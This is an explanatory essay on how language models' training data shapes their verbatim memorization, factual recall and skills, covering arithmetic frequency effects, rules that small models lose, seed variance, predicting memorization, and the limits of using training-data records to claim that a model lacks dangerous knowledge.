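Early models multiplied common numbers much more accurately than rare ones, whereas a person who has learned to multiply can do it with any number. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training data than when it was among the least common tenth, although even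 those numbers appeared millions of times. It was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23.

The gap was smaller for addition, at 17 points. The gap disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, once the prompt contained eight or more worked examples. Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the gaps. Common numbers are often small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply.

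Newer models nearly always get sums of this size right. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports 97.7–99.6% accuracy on two-digit arithmetic, with lower accuracy at four and six digits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% on multiplication up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four, and all of them failed at 15. Long numbers are rare in text, but multiplying them also takes more work. By hand, two eight-digit numbers require 64 single-digit products, and two 15-digit numbers require 225.

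The models' mistakes suggest they calculate at least part of the answer. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when small Qwen models got one of the last digits of a product wrong, the digit was usually still correctly odd or even. Higher digits were often off by one, as if the model had made a carrying error. We wouldn't expect either pattern if the models were only recalling answers they had seen.

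How often digits appear in training data still affects the mistakes models make. Numbers in ordinary text begin with 1 about 30% of the time and with 9 less than 5%. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found this kind of skew in OLMo's corpus and a stronger skew in the first wrong digit of models' answers.

The probability of the answer can affect accuracy outside arithmetic too. Decoding a simple cipher takes the same steps whether or not the result makes sense, but GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable series of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason, did much better than its predecessors but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text.

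### Rules that a model learns and then loses

Models trained on different corpora tend to acquire skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave 91 small tasks to checkpoints of models with up to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late. Across 45 pairs of models, the average correlation between the orders was 0.81. It was 0.87 for two models trained on very different mixes, one mostly natural language and the other with much more code. The exact choice of documents therefore seems to have little effect on the order in which models learn common skills.

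Training data can strongly affect whether a small model keeps a skill. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) tracked a pronoun rule in models with 11.5 million parameters. After "Sue cried because", the model should give "she" a higher probability than "he". They used "Tom cried because" as a control.

In one run on web text, the model got 94% of the "she" tests right by step 925, including tests with sentence templates it had not trained on. By step 3,500 it got almost none of them right, though it still passed the "he" tests. The researchers had not changed the training data, which still contained examples of the rule.

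The models kept the rule in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and in none of the nine on web text. More training data affected how far accuracy fell, but not whether the models kept the rule. Li and Sreedhar conclude that this depends on how often the corpus contains examples where the rule overrides a competing pattern, here the general preference for "he". They measured the difference between the log probabilities of "she" and "he" after girls' names. In the two runs where this measurement was reliable, the difference reached zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy.

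The two corpora differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the stories. When they changed "she" to "he" wherever "she" correctly followed a girl's name, the model no longer followed the rule in any of the three runs. They then tested a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", by changing some correct uses of "an" to "a".

| Share of correct "an" changed to "a" | Correct examples for each incorrect one | Final accuracy |
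|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy on unrelated skills stayed within five points. With half of the examples changed, the corpus still contained about 243,000 correct uses of "an", but now even more incorrect ones. Counting only the correct examples would not have revealed the main reason for the decline.

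Adding evidence worked much less well than corrupting it. Li and Sreedhar inserted sentences that followed the pronoun rule into the web text, at up to three times the density at which the rule survived in the stories. The rule did not recover in any run that still passed the control test. Concentrating the additions before the point where the rule usually collapsed didn't help either. One model followed the rule perfectly while the additions lasted, then lost it again.

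This result complicates their conclusion about frequency, because enough examples should have preserved the rule. The added sentences used different names from the test, so the models may have learned a pattern that applied only to the added names. Li and Sreedhar suggest instead that the rules a model keeps may be determined early in training.

Their attempt to predict which rules would survive also failed. Their main counting method missed girls' names in the web text because the tokenizer had split the names into pieces. Of the 42 predictions they registered in advance, 22 were right, 12 were wrong, and they could not score the other eight.

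The loss of the pronoun rule also seems to affect mainly small models. Pythia models of every size tested learned the rule early, but the smallest lost it most completely, and those with at least 410 million parameters kept it. Nobody has repeated the edits on larger models, which might lose rarer rules in the same way.

### Memorized text, facts and skills compared

A page that explains how to calculate a slope could help a model memorize the text, learn the definition of a slope, and learn to calculate one. Extra copies of the page would make the model more likely to recite it. Rewording the definition in different ways would help the model answer questions about slopes, and worked examples with different numbers would help it calculate new ones.

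| | What in the corpus best predicts it | How researchers test it | How it can fail despite ample data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | Exact or nearly exact copies, relative to the size of the corpus | Give the opening of a text and compare the continuation | Other text dilutes the copies, or the training rule skips some tokens |
| Factual recall | Documents that connect the subject with the answer, especially in varied wordings | Ask about the fact in several ways, without supporting text | The model never encodes the fact, or encodes it but can't state it when asked |
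| Skill | Varied examples of the procedure, relative to examples of competing patterns | Set new problems, including long ones and ones with improbable answers | A competing pattern wins, the problem is too long, or the prompt doesn't elicit the skill |

A test can miss a skill that a model has, much as it can miss a stored fact. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's responses, as a full stop with line breaks followed by "Okay". The model's scores on five mathematics and coding tests rose to 1.4 to 1.9 times what they had been. Two tokens can't have taught the model mathematics, so it must already have had much of the skill.

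The evidence is strongest for verbatim memorization, because researchers can insert a text a chosen number of times and measure the effect. For facts, they can delete the relevant documents, although they will miss some. For skills, most controlled experiments use small models and simple rules, and nobody can reliably count all the documents that contribute to a large model's ability to reason.

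## Would a complete record of the training data tell us what the model learned?

A complete record of the training data would not tell us what a model learned, because training on the same documents can produce models that have memorized different texts and learned different facts. If the record also included the order of the documents, the training program and the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run, it could determine the model exactly. But the only known way to find out what the model learned would still be to run the training and test the result.

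### What a list of documents leaves open

Suppose a developer published a list of every document in a model's training corpus, with the number of copies of each. Forty of the documents mention both Ilse Varga, an invented person, and Szeged, her birthplace. We want to know whether the model can identify her birthplace.

We would have to work out how many times those 40 documents exposed the model to the fact. Some may mention Varga and Szeged without connecting them, as Kandpal and colleagues often found when they read such documents. Others may be near-duplicates, and the number of copies depends on how closely two texts have to match. In Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, the new model still completed 40% of the sequences when the researchers had deleted only exact copies. That share fell to 8% when they deleted any text that shared 20 consecutive tokens with a sequence, and to 2.6%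 when they lowered the threshold to ten. They doubt that any single match length can define what was in the training data.

The list also doesn't show the order in which the model saw the documents. The gaps between the 40 documents affect how much the model forgets, and their position in training affects how likely it is to memorize them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that early experiments suggested position had no effect on memorization, but later ones with better methods found that models are more likely to memorize text they see late in training. *Train Once, Answer All* found a similar bias using hidden marks, made by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of some training texts. The marks were easier to detect in the finished model if the texts had come later in training.

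Even if we know the order of the training data, we also need to know the model's size and training settings, because both affect how much it retains.

What the model learned about Varga also depends on every other document, because documents compete for the model's capacity. The list contains them all, but nobody has a formula for predicting their combined effect. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, removing a tenth of the biographies was enough for a model to learn many of the rest. The competition also changes during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10–20% of the way through, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. They suggest that a model's remaining capacity, its grasp of language and the competing text at each stage all interact, and note that no theory yet predicts memorization from the three together.

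Even if we could show that the model encodes Varga's birthplace, it might produce it only when completing one passage, and not when asked where she was born. If none of the documents gave her birthplace, the model might still infer it from other information in the corpus. We would then have to work out everything the corpus implies about her, and which of those things this model infers.

Researchers who control the training data face the same difficulty. *Train Once, Answer All* aimed to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model some invented facts by the end of training, and did not try to calculate in advance how many mentions that would take. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts, then raised or lowered how often they appeared in later training text. By repeatedly testing the model and adjusting the text, the program brought the final measurement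 to 0.05, fairly close to the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

### A determined result that takes a training run to calculate

Training can be completely repeatable, in which case everything the model learned is knowable in principle. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the seed fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the finished model depended only on the seed and on which passage they inserted. To check this, they calculated a digest of the parameters, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one bit changed. After 199 steps, the digests from two different machines were identical.

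Large training runs are harder to repeat exactly. Liu and colleagues mention hardware randomness as one thing that can differ between runs, so a record would also have to cover that randomness to determine the resulting model.

A result can be determined before anyone knows it, as the trillionth digit of π was before someone calculated it. For a language model, the calculation is the training run, and measuring the effect of a single example takes two runs, one with the example and one without. Nobody has shown that a shortcut is impossible, and developers already have one for the average loss, which they can forecast from the size of the model and the amount of computation.

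Whether a record of the training data is enough also depends on what we want to know. Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out that researchers who trace a model's behaviour to its training data often confuse two questions. One is how a document affected this particular model, given the order of training. The other is how the document would affect a model on average if we shuffled the data and trained again. The answers can differ because later documents have more influence, and a record without the order can only help with the second question.

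Someone has to test the model after training, and tests can miss what it learned, as the work on hidden knowledge shows. Tests can also disagree. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) compared extraction with membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Success at one did not correlate with success at the other, so a text that one test does not detect may show up on the other.

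Testing a model on all of its training data also takes a lot of computation. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* that running a whole corpus through a finished model once takes about a third as much computation as training the model. They therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, about 3% of the text. That was enough to study verbatim memorization, but it did not test whether the models knew any facts.

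### Predicting memorization from a cheaper run

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues imagine an engineer who is about to train a large model and wants to be sure it won't memorize a small set of sensitive texts. The engineer could first train a smaller model on the same data, or stop the large one partway through training, and check which texts that model has memorized.

The researchers tried both methods with the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They counted a sequence as memorized if a model given its first 32 tokens produced exactly the next 32. They used each smaller model to predict which sequences the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. Precision is the share of sequences memorized by the smaller model that the large one also memorized. Recall is the share of sequences memorized by the large model that the smaller one also memorized.

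The table converts their results to what an engineer would see for every 1,000 sequences the largest model memorized. Training compute is expressed as the number of parameters relative to the largest model, since all the models trained on the same amount of text.

| Model used to predict | Cost | Precision | Recall | Memorized sequences missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 | 803 | 9 |
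| 410 million | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 | 599 | 26 |
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 | 446 | 44 |
| 2.8 billion | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 | 342 | 66 |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 | 205 | 104 |

If a small model recites a sensitive text, the large one very probably will too, but Biderman and colleagues conclude that a small model's failure to memorize a text gives no strong guarantee that a larger one won't. They consider such a miss more serious than a false alarm, because the engineer would pay for a full training run and get a model that could leak the text, whereas a false alarm only wastes a cheap model.

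Early checkpoints of the large model predicted no better than smaller models trained with similar compute. After 16% of training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized half of the sequences it would have memorized by the end. After 58%, it had memorized 71% of them, while the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about the same compute to train, had memorized 80%. Biderman, Khan and colleagues say this study found that checkpoints predict better than smaller models. They may have relied on an early draft, which reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error that the study's researchers later corrected.

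Duan and colleagues tried to predict memorization from the number of copies of a text and how much software could compress it. Both measures helped, but much uncertainty remained, which the researchers attribute to factors such as the order of the data and the state of the model when it is trained on the text.

Prashanth and colleagues used more features, including how rare a text's tokens are, and made separate predictions for their three groups of texts. This worked better than treating all texts alike, except for rare texts, where the predictor produced many false positives. For texts with more than five copies, the exact number hardly affected the prediction, so a perfect count might add little there. One of the most useful features was how well the model already predicted the text, which can only be measured with a trained model.

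*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a neural network to predict memorization and found that its predictions were more accurate for texts the model hadn't memorized. However, if a model memorizes only a small share of its corpus, a predictor can be right about nearly all of the unmemorized texts and still miss many of the memorized ones.

Eichin and colleagues got the best recent scores by combining a checkpoint's loss on a text with measurements of how training updates affect that text. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, their predictor was right 90.6% of the time after 7% of training and 96.1% after 28%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was right 88.3% of the time after 7%. By then, the models could already reproduce many of the texts, so some of these predictions were about something that had already happened.

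Eichin and colleagues tested the predictor on only 128 sequences, half of them memorized. Memorized sequences are much rarer in a real corpus. Suppose a model memorizes 1% of a million sequences, and the predictor correctly classifies 96.1% of the memorized sequences and 96.1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,610 sequences as memorized and wrongly flag 38,610, so about four in five flagged sequences would not be memorized. The researchers present the predictor as a proof of concept because calculating their measurements for a whole corpus would take too much computation.

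### The same data with a different seed

Repeated training runs show how much a list of documents does not determine about the resulting model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 runs on the same 300-billion-token corpus, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting parameters and how the documents were shuffled into batches, so the study can't separate their effects.

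For a given size, models with different seeds got similar average scores on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, whose loss spiked during training and whose final scores were lower. Statistics of their parameters began to look unusual long before their scores fell. Even so, the researchers could not reliably predict a run's final performance from these statistics until the run had completed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

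Individual answers varied much more than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. On two science tests, it settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5%.

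Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing. The models were small, and on several other tests none of them did better than chance. Larger models that answer more questions correctly should agree more often.

Liu and colleagues found the same contrast with memorized text in a larger model. They ran the same training five times with the exact copies removed. The five models completed similar numbers of the 151,598 deleted sequences, between 60,035 and 66,077 each. But only 34,185 sequences were common to all five, or 56% of those that the first model completed.

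If each model had completed a random 41% of the sequences, all five would have had only about 1,800 completed sequences in common. The corpus therefore makes some sequences far more likely to be completed than others, but whether a model completes many of the rest depends on randomness in training. The test also exaggerates the differences between models, because a single wrong token counts as a failure. The first model came within five token edits of completing another 14% of the sequences.

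Common grammatical skills depend less on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds in each of 96 configurations and tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena. It converted accuracy to a score from 0 to 1 that gives little weight to differences near chance. The median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.020, and 90% of gaps were at most 0.160. Gaps tended to be larger for phenomena the models had learned less well.

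These results suggest that the seed matters most for things a model has only just learned or only just failed to learn. A model should learn Dante's birthplace from a web corpus shuffled in almost any order. But one model may learn a fact with only a handful of mentions while another doesn't, even though the record of their training documents would be the same.

### When averages are enough

A developer could fairly reply that averages are what matter. Laboratories use forecasts of the loss to plan training runs and catch problems early. Researchers can also predict some test scores, and Smith and colleagues' formula uses two numbers to explain 60% of the variance in the quality of models' references. Someone who wants to know whether more medical text will make a model better at medicine doesn't need to know which medical facts it will learn.

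Biderman, Khan and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, that developers need no deeper theory as long as experiments, benchmarks and later fixes keep improving their models. They accept that these methods work, but object that developers can't use them to anticipate failures, and that what works for a model of one size may be a poor guide to the next. For most decisions about training data, though, a good average is the most useful thing a developer could have.

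Average accuracy is much less useful when the question is about one fact. Suppose a predictor uses a complete record of the corpus to predict whether the model will learn each of a million facts, and 95% of its predictions are right. The other 50,000 are wrong, and nothing in the output shows which ones they are.

Suppose also that the model will actually know 900,000 of the facts, and that the predictor is equally accurate for known and unknown ones:

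| | Predictor says "known" | Predictor says "not known" |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | 855,000 | 45,000 |
| Model doesn't know it | 5,000 | 95,000 |

The predictor's estimate that the model knows 86% of the facts is close to the true figure of 90%, and anyone who knows its error rate can correct for the difference. It is also right about 95% of the individual facts. But of the 140,000 facts that it marks as not known, the model knows 45,000, or nearly a third.

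### Claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge

These errors matter most when a single fact could do harm and a developer claims the model hasn't learned it. Suppose the developer lists 100 dangerous facts, and the predictor marks them all as not learned. If these are typical of the facts it marks that way, the model will have learned roughly 32 of them. The developer can't tell which ones, and a person who already has the rest of a dangerous procedure may need only one.

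The errors matter less if a person needs the model to supply many facts together. If a procedure requires 20 facts and the model has an independent one-in-three chance of having learned each, the chance that it has learned all 20 is about one in 3.5 billion. The real chance would be higher, because facts about one subject often appear in the same documents, and a model that learns one is more likely to learn the others. Still, an estimate that the model hasn't learned most of a subject is useful evidence that it can't supply the whole procedure.

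An average is also enough when a developer is comparing two ways of filtering a corpus and needs to know which removes more of a subject. If anyone can find a fact with an ordinary web search, it makes little difference whether the model has learned it too.

Once the model exists, a developer with a short list of dangerous facts can test it directly instead of relying on a predictor. They can ask about each fact in several wordings, let the model reason, and repeat the questions after further training on related text, which may bring out knowledge the model failed to state before. If the model fails every time, that is much better evidence that it doesn't know the fact than a forecast from the corpus would be, but it only covers the facts on the list.
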